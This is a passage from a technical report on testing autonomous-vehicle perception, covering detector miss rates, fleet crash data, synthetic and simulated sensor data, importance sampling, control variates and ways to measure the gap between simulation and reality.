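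That step is uncertain, because these miss rates are thousands of times higher and the rarest failures may have different causes. The detectors also had to locate each object accurately in a single frame, so some "missed" objects were detected slightly out of place, and a wrong label can look like a miss by both detectors. The correlation could therefore be lower in real encounters, or higher if one obstruction hides an object from both sensors throughout an approach. Even so, the data rule out assuming by default that the detectors' misses are independent.

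Ordinary recordings may contain few of the faults that matter most for redundancy. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensor faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. It found that public datasets of adverse conditions concentrate on weather. Its toolkit adds 94 kinds of fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings, so testers can check whether one sensor still finds an object when another is faulty. Such tests cannot measure how often two faults occur together on the road.

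Redundancy can also increase false detections. If the car stops whenever either sensor detects a sign, it reacts to the false detections of both. If it stops only when both detect a sign, it misses every sign that either sensor misses, or up to 2 in 10,000. A single network that combines camera and lidar data from the start has no separate miss rates to multiply, so testers have to test it as a whole.

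### From test miles to fleet records

The best-known calculation of this kind, which concerns whole cars, is in Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. *Driving to Safety* applied the zero-failure rule to the American death rate and found that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 mph. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the zero-failure rule would require only a few million miles without one. The report concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale.

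Gottschalk and colleagues used a similar calculation for Germany to estimate how many labeled images would be needed. They assumed that automated cars should be at least ten times safer than human drivers and that perception errors may account for only part of the permitted risk. Their lowest estimate was 1.5 trillion frames, which would cost €1.16 trillion to label by hand, about a third of Germany's annual economic output.

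Waymo's fleet has since driven almost as far as RAND's first figure. In September 2026, the company reported 271 million miles without a driver and 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). It put the reduction at 82% (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. With that many crashes, chance alone would move the reduction only between about 79% and 85%.

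The comparison with human drivers is less certain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that human drivers' crashes may be underreported by 60% and injuries by 25%. The result also depends on whether the human figures come from similar streets. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo itself reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The fleet data are strong evidence that these cars have had far fewer injury crashes than people, but much weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the fleet's distance at the rate RAND used. The data also combine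 miles driven with many software versions.

Crash records are even less informative about perception alone. A car can miss a pedestrian who stays on the sidewalk, and nothing happens. It can also detect everything correctly and still get hit from behind. Even if missed objects caused all 185 injury crashes, the total number of misses would be unknown. It would be 18,500 if 1 miss in 100 led to such a crash, and 1.85 million if 1 in 10,000 did. The crash count puts an upper limit on how often misses led to injuries in the cities where the cars drove and with the planner they used. With a more aggressive planner, more of the same misses could cause crashes.

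The fleet's recordings are more useful for testing perception than its crash count. A car passes 30,000 stop signs in 150,000 miles at the rate assumed earlier, 200 per 1,000 miles. That distance is less than a thousandth of what Waymo has driven, so testers can draw the encounters from hundreds of days, streets and cars, and few of them will share a cause. Labeling is then the main cost. Labeling all 58 frames of every approach by hand would cost €1.3 million at the lowest price Gottschalk and colleagues assume, about €0.78 per frame.

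## What can simulation and synthetic data test?

Synthetic data is sensor data that software wholly or partly generates. Unlike real recordings, it takes almost no work to label, because a program that draws a stop sign can also record the sign's position. The program can also draw hundreds of signs in a combination of fog, damage and low light that cars seldom encounter. However, testers can't be certain that the detector would respond to a real sign in the same way.

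Simulation also allows closed-loop tests, in which the planner acts on the detector's boxes, the car brakes or steers, and the simulator produces the next image from the car's new position. In an open-loop test, the detector receives a fixed series of images, and testers score its boxes. A closed-loop test can show whether the car avoids a collision, but the simulator must produce images from places where no real camera has been and simulate road users who react to the car.

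### Altering real images

The smallest change to a recording is to add fog, glare or rain. Fog has a simple formula. If a pixel shows a surface at distance d with brightness J, and the fog itself has brightness A, the new brightness is

I = J e^(−βd) + A(1 − e^(−βd))

where β is the density of the fog. Visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, is about 3/β. With a visibility of 100 meters, a sign 50 meters away keeps 22% of its contrast, and a sign 80 meters away keeps 9%. The program needs a distance for every pixel, which it takes from lidar or estimates from the image. If it gives a sign the distance of the trees behind it, the sign gets too much fog.

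Such images can be used to measure how much fog makes the detector miss an object that it found in the original. Nothing else in the picture has changed, so the fog must have caused the miss. Hawkins's engineers used their artificial haze this way. The labels come from the original image, so any mistakes in them carry over. In thick fog, the labels can also include objects that are impossible to detect, since a sign 150 meters away keeps only 1% of its contrast.

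The typical fault in recordings altered to add bad weather is that the rest of the scene still looks like a clear day. The road is dry, the other cars have their headlights off, and the lidar data shows no fog. Added rain may lack the drops that stay on a lens from one frame to the next, and added glare may not darken the rest of the picture as it would when a real camera shortens its exposure. Altered recordings, like the originals, are suitable only for open-loop tests.

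### Rendering whole scenes

A renderer uses a three-dimensional model of a street to calculate how much light reaches each pixel of a virtual camera. A sensor model then simulates lens blur, noise and exposure. For lidar, the program calculates where each virtual pulse hits a surface. For radar, every object has a signature that describes how strongly it reflects. Testers can move any object and repeat the scene exactly, and the car can drive anywhere, so rendering suits closed-loop tests.

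The simulator supplies exact labels, but they can still be a poor reference for scoring a detector. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* shows an image with a pedestrian's arm visible at the edge. The pedestrian's reference box is far larger than the arm, probably because of a single pixel lower down. The detector drew a sensible box around the arm, but the scoring software counted it as a false detection.

Rendered sensor data often differs noticeably from real data, and making it more realistic takes more computing. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reported that physics-based sensor simulation was too slow for real-time tests of a complete driving system. A simulated scene also contains only what someone put there. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) tested a self-parking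 car whose camera detector was trained on simulated images. The detector usually failed to recognize unfamiliar objects such as animals, because its training images had none. The simulator could expose this fault only if someone thought to put an animal in the car park.

### A pedestrian brake tested entirely in simulation

SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, exists only in a commercial simulator called Pro-SiVIC. Its 2022 safety case covers rural roads by day with one pedestrian at a time. The researchers generated the images with a parameter sweep, which runs every combination of chosen values. Pedestrians crossed the road from either side at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, which makes 560 combinations. In another 56, they walked along the road. Running all 616 with each of eight human figures gave 4,928 scenarios. The researchers added 100 more with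 plain shapes such as cubes and cones, which the car should ignore.

The camera was stationary in all these scenes, so they were used for open-loop tests. The verification data contained 208,884 images and three pedestrian figures that were not in the training data: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. For pedestrians within 80 meters, the detector failed to return a box in only 210 of about 152,000 images. It made 330 false detections, or 0.21 per 100 images, which was twice the permitted rate.

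A second network, which rejects objects unlike the pedestrians in the training data, reduced false detections to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. Over all distances, the construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The requirements still held, but the verification data contained only three pedestrian figures, too few to show how many kinds of real pedestrian the second network would reject.

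The closed-loop tests of SMIRK used a pedestrian in 25 scenarios and a plain shape in 13. SMIRK detected the pedestrian in the first possible frame every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 meters away and ran toward the car, which was traveling at 16 m/s and hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 meters away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. An open-loop score would not have shown either collision, because the detector made no mistake.

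The car never braked for a shape, and the researchers got the same verdicts when they repeated the scenarios with small random changes. These results are weak evidence about ghost braking on real roads, where shadows, mailboxes and advertising boards can look like people. All the pedestrians also had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared a simpler one. The researchers acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

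### Rebuilding real drives

Neural reconstruction lets a simulator reproduce the variety of a real street. One method, Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a huge number of soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, color and opacity. A program adjusts the blobs until the images it renders from the recorded camera positions match the originals. It can then show the street from 2 meters farther left, without a parked van or with an extra pedestrian. Labels for recorded objects come from the original recording, so an object left unlabeled there is also unlabeled in the simulation. The simulator supplies labels for objects that testers add.

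*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt drives from nuScenes in this way and tested four driving networks on them. The table gives the object-detection accuracy (mAP) of two of the networks, UniAD and VAD, in 17 rebuilt scenes.

| Images | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.380 | 0.202 |
| Rebuilt, on the recorded path | 0.265 | 0.170 |
| Rebuilt, 3 meters to the side | 0.242 | 0.149 |

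These were the best results of the seven reconstruction methods in the comparison. Even so, UniAD lost 30% of its mAP while the car was still on the recorded path, so it may miss objects in a rebuilt scene that it would detect on the road. A second network had already repaired blurs and holes in the rebuilt images. With those repairs, UniAD detected 69% of the pedestrians that the researchers added to the scenes, compared to 54% without them.

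AETHER marks a moment of a test as trusted if the car points within 10 degrees of its recorded direction and is within a set distance of the recorded path, 3 meters for UniAD and 2 meters for VAD. Within that distance, the detector keeps at least 90% of its score on rebuilt images. Because that baseline comes from rebuilt images, even a trusted image can be much harder for the detector than a real one.

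The researchers then ran 656 closed-loop tests twice, once with the other vehicles repeating their recorded movements and once with them braking when something blocked their way.

| Collisions in 656 tests | Recorded traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not the tested car's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The tested car's fault | 113 | 139 |

Nearly all the collisions in the top row were rear-end crashes. A vehicle following its recorded course hit the tested car because that car was no longer where the original car had been. Testers who counted these crashes would have blamed the driving network for a flaw in the simulation. The paper's abstract also states that recorded traffic hides collisions that the tested car causes, but the evidence for that is weak because the rise from 113 to 139 could be due to chance.

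The tested car was at fault in 139 collisions, 64% of which happened at a trusted moment. Poor images may have contributed to the others. Li and colleagues did not test whether their reacting traffic behaves like real drivers, and AETHER does not yet simulate weather or traffic lights.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) turns a recording into a scenario that testers can edit in CARLA, a conventional simulator, and renders the images with a reconstruction method called Gaussian splatting. On one urban drive, a camera-based driving network behaved more as it had on the real road when given these images than when given CARLA's own.

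### Recording a railway line for virtual tests

Trains suit this approach because a train's route is fixed, and engineers can record all of it in advance. In 2025, Wild, Becker and colleagues, in *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, described how the German Aerospace Center would test perception for driverless trains on branch lines. The process has five steps:

1. A conventional train with a driver and extra sensors records the line.
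2. Software turns the track, buildings, trees and other fixed objects into labeled three-dimensional models.
3. Engineers or software divide the line into situations such as open track, level crossings and stations.
4. For each situation, a program generates test cases with moving objects. For example, a car might block an unprotected level crossing, which the recording is unlikely to show.
5. Engineers combine the results into a verdict for the whole line and a list of weak spots.

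The researchers want to copy the actual line because an earlier study of road images found that differences in local geometry, such as lane width, harmed detection more than a lack of visual realism. They list nine requirements for the simulator. For instance, it must produce consistent data for all the train's sensors, including the antenna that reads balises, which are transponders fixed to the track. It must also let the train adjust its sensors during a test and support checking whether the detector's confidence values match real probabilities.

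No existing tool meets all nine. The researchers want to connect several simulators through OSI, a standard interface from the car industry, but OSI has no object classes for balises, railway switches or railway signals, and it cannot transmit timetables. Their paper describes a plan and reports no experiment, so it does not show how well a detector's results on the virtual line would match its results on the real one. A recording shows the line in only one season, so testing with snow or summer vegetation would need further recordings or artificial changes.

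### Video from world models

A generative world model is a neural network that has learned from driving videos to predict what the camera will see next, given the previous frames and the car's movements. Testers can request a scene, such as a snowy junction with a cyclist on the left, without having a recording of that street, and can vary the request hundreds of times. This makes world models useful for finding situations that might confuse a detector.

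The weak point is the labels, which come from either the testers' request or an automatic labeler. If testers ask for a cyclist and the video shows none, the test will wrongly record that the detector missed one. According to Li and colleagues, videos made without an explicit three-dimensional model also suffer from invented content and inconsistencies over space and time, and they take a lot of computing. For example, a van might change shape after passing behind a tree, which would cause a tracking error that doesn't reflect a flaw in the tracker.

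*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compared ten image generators. It found that when a perception model gives similar outputs on a real and a generated scene, this is poor evidence that the model relied on the same parts of both.

### Giving the planner realistic mistakes

A perception error model replaces both the sensors and the detector in a simulation. The simulator provides an exact list of objects and their positions, and the error model turns it into the kind of list a real detector would return, with some objects missing or out of place. To build the model, engineers run the detector on labeled recordings and estimate how the probability of each error depends on conditions such as distance and how much of the object is hidden. If the detector finds 80% of half-hidden cars at 40 meters, the model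 omits such cars 20% of the time.

Testers can then test, without generating images, whether the planner copes with the detector's mistakes. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted error models to the nuScenes dataset and connected them to the driving software Apollo. They compared virtual cars equipped with a camera, a lidar or both, and reported that the tests exposed limitations in current detection scores.

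Simple error models treat each object separately, so they leave out some common faults, such as two boxes for one car or a whole group of pedestrians in the wrong place. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to imitate the complete output of three camera detectors. The network receives the true objects, a map and a set of random numbers, and each set of numbers produces a different pattern of plausible errors. Searching for numbers that would make a planner crash raised its collision rate by up to 85%.

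An error model can't reveal a new weakness in the detector, because the detector never runs during the test. If the labeled recordings contain no fog, the model will reproduce clear-weather mistakes even in simulated fog. Its errors also depend on the original labels, so a pedestrian that both the annotators and the detector missed does not count as an error.

### Searching for rare failures

A parameter sweep like SMIRK's is easy to explain and repeat, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and a failure may still lie between two of the chosen values.

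Guided search uses the result of each run to choose the next. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. It began with ten scenarios and measured how close each came to a collision. It then combined and slightly changed the most dangerous ones to make new scenarios, and repeated the process for 150 minutes.

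The researchers ran the search in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and found failures in both, but the details differed. The only consistent finding was that the system was likely to fail when the car drove faster than 72 km/h. Some of the differences may have come from how the simulators modeled sensors and movement, so testers should try to reproduce a simulated failure elsewhere before they change the product.

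If 200 of 500 runs in a guided search end in a crash, the 40% measures how well the search finds failures, not the system's failure rate. Importance sampling can estimate the failure rate from such a search by correcting for how much more likely the search made each failure.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its detector misses the person in five successive frames. An error model gives a 2% chance of a miss in each frame, independently of the others. The probability of a crash is then

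0.02⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹

Ordinary simulation would need about 310 million runs to produce one crash. The testers therefore raise the chance of a miss to 50%. A crash now happens in one run in 32, so 3,200 runs produce about 100 crashes. To correct for the change, they give each crash a weight, which is its probability under the error model divided by its probability in the altered simulation:

(0.02 / 0.5)⁵ = 1.02 × 10⁻⁷

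The estimated crash probability is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs:

100 × 1.02 × 10⁻⁷ / 3,200 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹

That answer is correct, and it took 3,200 runs instead of hundreds of millions. Without the weights, the crash rate would appear to be 3%, about ten million times too high.

However, this answer is right only for the error model. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real pedestrians wears clothing that makes the detector miss them in 90% of frames. The detector's average miss rate could still be 2%, but the probability of a crash would be at least 0.001 × 0.9⁵ = 0.0006, about 180,000 times the estimate. Running more simulations with the same error model would not reveal this.

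Real problems also need a good choice of what to make more likely. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, simulated a car following another at 70 km/h until the one in front braked. They fitted an error model to a camera detector's results on about 37,500 labeled objects from KITTI, and compared three ways of running the simulation:

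| Method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection as in the error model | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection lowered to 50% throughout | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| The same | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Detection lowered where the program learned that it matters | 100, after 1,000 for learning | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The method that produced the most crashes gave by far the worst nonzero estimate. A crash requires missed detections only when the cars are close. With detection at 50% throughout, each run also contained many needless misses at safe distances. These made the run so improbable that its weight was almost zero. The learning program left detection nearly unchanged at safe distances and lowered it when the cars came close. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki,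 Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a related method that gave more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling on four systems.

An estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ means one crash in 200 trillion such braking maneuvers, which is not credible for a real car. The error model treats missed detections in successive frames as independent, given the object's type, position, direction and visibility. The researchers acknowledge that it leaves out weather and time of day. It also cannot produce false detections. The method is still useful for finding the most likely ways to crash under the model, which in this case involve a run of missed detections just as the gap closes.

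### Which claims can simulation support alone?

A simulated failure is convincing on its own if it does not depend on how realistic the sensor data looks. For example, the SMIRK car braked late even though the detector had already found the pedestrian. A missed object in a rendered image is not conclusive, so testers have to look for the same miss in real images.

| Kind of data | Finding a fault | Comparing two releases |
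|---|---|---|
| Altered real images | Yes, if people can still see the object | Yes, for that particular alteration |
| Rendered scenes | Yes for planning and braking; detector faults need checking | Only if the images are about equally hard for both releases |
| Rebuilt drives | As for rendered scenes, but only near the recorded path | As for rendered scenes |
| Video from world models | Only possible faults, which people must check | No, unless people have checked the labels |
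| Perception error models | Yes, in the planner | Yes for two planners; two detectors each need their own model |

A simulator can rank two releases wrongly if its images are not equally hard for both. In the AETHER scenes, UniAD's mAP on rebuilt images was 70% of its mAP on real images, while VAD's was 84%. If two releases with real scores of 0.38 and 0.33 differed in the same way, they would score 0.27 and 0.28 on rebuilt images, and the worse release would rank higher. Two versions of one network will usually be more alike than UniAD and VAD, but a small lead in simulation could still come from the images.

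None of these methods can establish an absolute failure rate on the road by itself. As with the weighted miss rates for rain, testers also need to know how often each scenario occurs, which simulation cannot tell them. The accuracy of each scenario's estimate also depends on how realistic the simulated sensors and road users are. SMIRK had two collisions in 25 scenarios, a rate of 8%, but the researchers chose the scenarios, so this isn't an estimate of how often a real car would hit someone.

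## How can anyone show that simulated results hold for real sensors?

The engineer in the Swedish group interviews who doubted synthetic sensor data also thought that proving it fit for validation would probably take more real data than testing without synthetic data. Simulated images have improved since then, but someone still has to prove with real data that they are good enough. How much real data that takes depends on what the testers want to show.

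### Correcting a miss rate with simulated results

Suppose a car maker introduces a new front camera. Test cars have recorded only 2,000 encounters with stop signs using it, but older cars have recorded another 100,000 with the old camera. A simulator can recreate those 100,000 encounters as the new camera would have captured them. The testers also simulate the first 2,000, so they have a real and a simulated version of each. In these pairs, the detector misses 40 signs in the real images and 40 in the simulated ones, with 36 signs missed in both. In the other 100,000 encounters, it misses 2.5% of the simulated signs.

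The simulated miss rate was only 2.0% in the pairs, so the pairs were probably a little easier than average. The real miss rate of 2.0% is then probably a little too low, and the testers can correct it:

2.0% + 0.88 × (2.5% − 2.0%) = 2.4%

Statisticians call this method control variates. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to automated driving. For each of n pairs, let Fᵢ be the real result and Gᵢ the simulated one, with 1 for a miss and 0 for a find. Let G′ⱼ be the results of the k encounters that have only a simulated version. The estimate is

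(1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

If the simulator makes signs harder to find by the same amount in both sets, the extra misses cancel. The best value of β is

β = k / (k + n) × Cov(F, G) / Var(G)

which is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.88 in the example. With this β, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(F) / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. With unlimited simulated encounters, the last factor shrinks to 1 − ρ², and testers need only that fraction of the real data for the same precision.

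| Correlation ρ | Real data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 2% |

If misses are rare and equally common in both versions, ρ is roughly the share of real misses that also occur in the simulator. In the example, that share is 36 of 40, or 0.90. The 95% interval around the miss rate then narrows from about ±0.6 to ±0.3 percentage points. Without the simulator, an interval that narrow would take about 9,600 real encounters instead of 2,000, so the engineer's objection is wrong in this case.

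Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip maker NVIDIA, similarly reduced the amount of real data needed, using actual drives. They had 138 real passages through intersections, a simulated version of each, and 781 passages that they only simulated. From these, they estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle as precisely as 807 real passages would have allowed. More simulation would have made the estimate more precise, but a simulated passage can never add more information than a real one. Even with perfect correlation, the 138 pairs and 781 simulated passages would therefore be equivalent to at most 919 real passages.

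The correlation in this test was 0.995, but that doesn't show that the simulated camera images were that good. The simulator rebuilt recorded scenes, so in both versions the nearest vehicle would be close at a busy intersection and far away at an empty one, even if the car's detector reacted quite differently to the simulated images. Missed detections would probably correlate much less.

Other results in the same paper support this caution. The researchers used a fast simulation, in which other vehicles follow fixed paths, to predict the results of a slower one in which they react. For the average error in the car's position near long vehicles, the correlation between the two was 0.79, and 350 slow runs gave as precise an estimate as 715 would have without the fast simulation. For the share of intersection scenes in which a collision was less than one second away, the correlation was about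 0.43, which limits the reduction in slow runs to 18%.

In a test with a four-legged robot, simulation did not reduce the number of real tests needed, because the real and simulated errors had a correlation of only 0.07. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the robot's commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but used 50 of the 200 pairs of real and simulated results. They write that the best version of this correction was equivalent to 38% more real tests, but the variances they report differ by only about 6%, so the gain was closer to 6%.

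### Where the engineer is right

The saving disappears when testers want to show that failures are very rare. Suppose again that a detector must miss fewer than 1 sign in 10,000. Whenever it misses a real sign, it either misses the simulated version as well or finds it. The real miss rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of two rates:

P(real miss) ≤ P(simulated miss) + P(real miss and simulated find)

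Testers can easily run millions of simulated encounters to put a tight limit on the first rate. Limiting the second requires pairs of real encounters and their simulated versions. If the testers allow 1 in 20,000 for each rate, they need about 60,000 pairs in which the detector never misses a real sign after finding its simulated version. A direct test needs only 30,000 real encounters without a miss, so validating the simulator would double the amount of real data needed.

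Control variates don't help here either. A detector that misses 1 sign in 10,000 will probably miss none in 2,000 pairs, and without any misses the correlation can't be calculated. Even with a few misses, the correlation is uncertain. If the simulator reproduces 36 of 40 real misses, the 95% interval for the true share is 76% to 97%, so the real data needed could be from about 6% to 42% of the usual amount. If it reproduces four out of four, the true share could still be as low as 40%.

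The pairs must also be representative of the conditions of use. Luo and colleagues assume that all real and simulated samples are drawn independently from those conditions, but they acknowledge that companies tend to collect interesting or dangerous drives instead. If all 2,000 pairs come from dry days and the detector misses 5% of signs in simulated rain, the miss rate in real rain could be 5% or 20%, because the formula includes no real results from rain. Testers can extend the dry-weather comparison to rain only by assuming that the simulated rain is accurate, which requires separate evidence. The method also estimates only averages.

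Testers can reuse the same pairs of recordings and rebuilt scenes for each new release of a detector, without another drive. They have to recalculate the correlation each time, since a new network may react differently to a flaw in the simulated images. They also have to keep these recordings away from the engineers who adjust the simulator, or the simulator may match the test scenes better than other scenes.

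### What should testers compare?

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measured the gap between simulation and reality or tried to reduce it. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, 96 compared driving behavior, 37 compared vehicle dynamics such as acceleration, and 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 used more than one of these four kinds of measure, and three used all four.

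For a perception system, the choices range from the images themselves to what the car does:

| Measure | What testers compare | What they may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Image similarity | Pixels, textures or overall appearance | A small object that is missing |
| Internal features | The numbers a network computes from each image | Whether the difference changes any detection |
| Detection scores | Recall or mAP on real and simulated images | Whether the detector misses the same objects |
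| Agreement on failures | Each object, found or missed in both versions | Whether the misses affect the car |
| Vehicle outcomes | Paths, stops and collisions | Perception errors that happened to do no harm |

Image similarity is the easiest measure to calculate, but a harmless difference can score worse than a dangerous one. Suppose an image has about two million pixels, with brightness levels from 0 to 255. If the simulated image is 10 levels too bright everywhere, the mean squared error is 100. If the simulator instead leaves out a distant pedestrian who covers 1,000 pixels and differs from the background by 100 levels, the error is only 4.8, about a twentieth as large.

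Simulated scenes can also look real but have the wrong layout. Wild and colleagues cite a study of lane width, which used maps from Germany and the United States, as a reason to copy actual railway lines. A realistic image of an American street may be a poor test for a detector that will be used in Germany.

Testers can compare real and simulated images by the internal features a neural network computes from them, which brings the comparison closer to what the detector uses. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a common score for generated images, compares the average and spread of these features across two sets of images. However, it uses a network trained on everyday photographs, and the detector may be sensitive to other details. Testers can use the detector's own features instead, but there is no obvious threshold above which a difference in features becomes dangerous, and some of the difference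 may come from something harmless, such as the color of the sky. Feature distances are therefore more useful for deciding which images to examine than for accepting a simulator.

Detection scores are easier to interpret, but two equal scores can hide complete disagreement. Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 real pedestrians. It also finds 900 of their simulated copies in each of two simulators:

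| Pedestrians | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Found in both versions | 890 | 810 |
| Missed in both versions | 90 | 10 |
| Missed only in reality | 10 | 90 |
| Missed only in simulation | 10 | 90 |

Recall is 0.90 in every case. The correlation between real and simulated misses is 0.89 in simulator A and zero in simulator B, where the two sets of misses overlap no more than they would by chance. An engineer fixing the 100 misses from simulator B would spend most of the time on faults that don't occur on the road and would not find 90 real misses.

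Lambertenghi and colleagues call the third row false confidence and the fourth false alarms. They recommend publishing the whole table, with routine cases listed separately from those near the pass mark. The two errors should have different limits, because a false alarm wastes engineers' time, while false confidence can put an unsafe detector on the road.

Agreement is harder to check when the simulated car leaves the recorded path, because there is usually no real image from the new position. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) uses a second camera on the same car to provide a real image for comparison. The software rebuilds each scene from the front camera alone and renders the front-left camera's view. The same detector then runs on the rendered and real front-left images, and the score measures how well its predictions on the two match. The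 paper's own method, GenRe+, had the highest agreement of those compared.

This test needs no human labels. If the detector misses a cyclist in both images, that counts as agreement, which is correct when the testers want to judge the simulator. But the average has the same weakness as recall. Most objects are easy to find in both images, so agreement can be high even if the simulator reproduces few of the detector's misses.

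### The same course in a room and in a simulator

Vehicle outcomes combine the effects of perception, planning and braking. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared these outcomes using a model car that drove around obstacles on indoor tracks. One of the two driving systems it tested was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The other located obstacles with a depth sensor and a conventional clustering algorithm, then planned a path around them.

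The researchers tested each system on the real course, on a simulated copy, and in two mixtures of real and simulated conditions. In the first mixture, the real car moved through the room, but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the second, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects drawn into it. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

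| Test | Real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Real sensors, virtual objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Both systems passed every run in all four kinds of test on an easier course, so comparing the results on that course alone would have made the simulator look perfect.

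The simulator was too hard for the camera network on one course and too easy in the other room. Across both, the network failed three of eight real runs and five of eight simulated ones. Those totals look fairly similar, but every simulated run had the opposite result to its real counterpart. No single correction factor could have fixed this, because the errors in the two places went in opposite directions.

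For the depth-sensor system, the researchers could find the cause of the real-world failures by giving the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, and the largest gap between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 meters. Perception errors had therefore caused the failures, and the simulated sensor data was too clean to produce them. The simulated car's movements were also wrong. Its left turning radius was 0.81 meters smaller than the real car's 1.79 meters, but this did not change whether it passed.

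The experiment had few runs. The difference between 0 of 5 and 5 of 5 is very unlikely to be chance, but a difference as large as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The match between 4 of 8 real failures and 4 of 8 with virtual objects is weaker evidence than it looks, because each result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to the gap for full-size cars with better sensors. The experiment is more useful as a warning against validating a simulator on easy scenarios and then trusting it on hard ones.

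Drawing virtual objects into real sensor data gave the most faithful results, but it requires a real car for every run, so testers cannot repeat it 100,000 times overnight. Before relying on a virtual pedestrian, testers also need to check that the detector responds to it as it would to a real person in the same place.

### Repeated runs and second simulators

Some simulators give different results when testers run the same scenario twice. This can happen when several programs run in parallel and one delivers an image slightly later the second time. At 50 km/h, a car travels an extra 0.7 meters before reacting if the image arrives 50 milliseconds late. That doesn't affect the test result if the car would otherwise stop 10 meters short of a pedestrian, but it can turn a passed test into a collision if the margin is half a meter.

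In *Methodology, Procedures and Protocols for Evaluation of Applications and Virtual Test Facilities*, a report from a French research project, Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues treat runs as deterministic if they are close enough for the purpose of the test, even if they aren't identical to the last decimal place. Testers can check this by running one unchanged release many times and recording how much the car's position, detections and final result vary.

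Without this check, random variation can look like progress. Suppose a car fails a scenario in 20% of runs. A single run has an 80% chance of passing, and testers need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If a test suite has 50 such scenarios and testers run each once with an old release and once with a new one, about 16 results will change even if the releases are identical. The new release will seem to have fixed about eight problems and introduced about eight others.

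Engineers can often remove the variation by fixing the time steps and the random numbers, but eight identical runs then give no more information than one. Results also vary in reality, where the model car failed in four of eight runs of the same course. A better approach is to keep each run repeatable but vary, from one run to the next, the starting position, sensor noise and delays within the ranges that engineers have measured on the real car. More runs reduce random error, but they can't correct a sensor model that is wrong in every run.

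A second simulator can expose some of those errors, as it did when researchers tested a pedestrian-warning system in both PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues cites other cases in which simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. It also describes methods that combine several simulators or search for failures across them.

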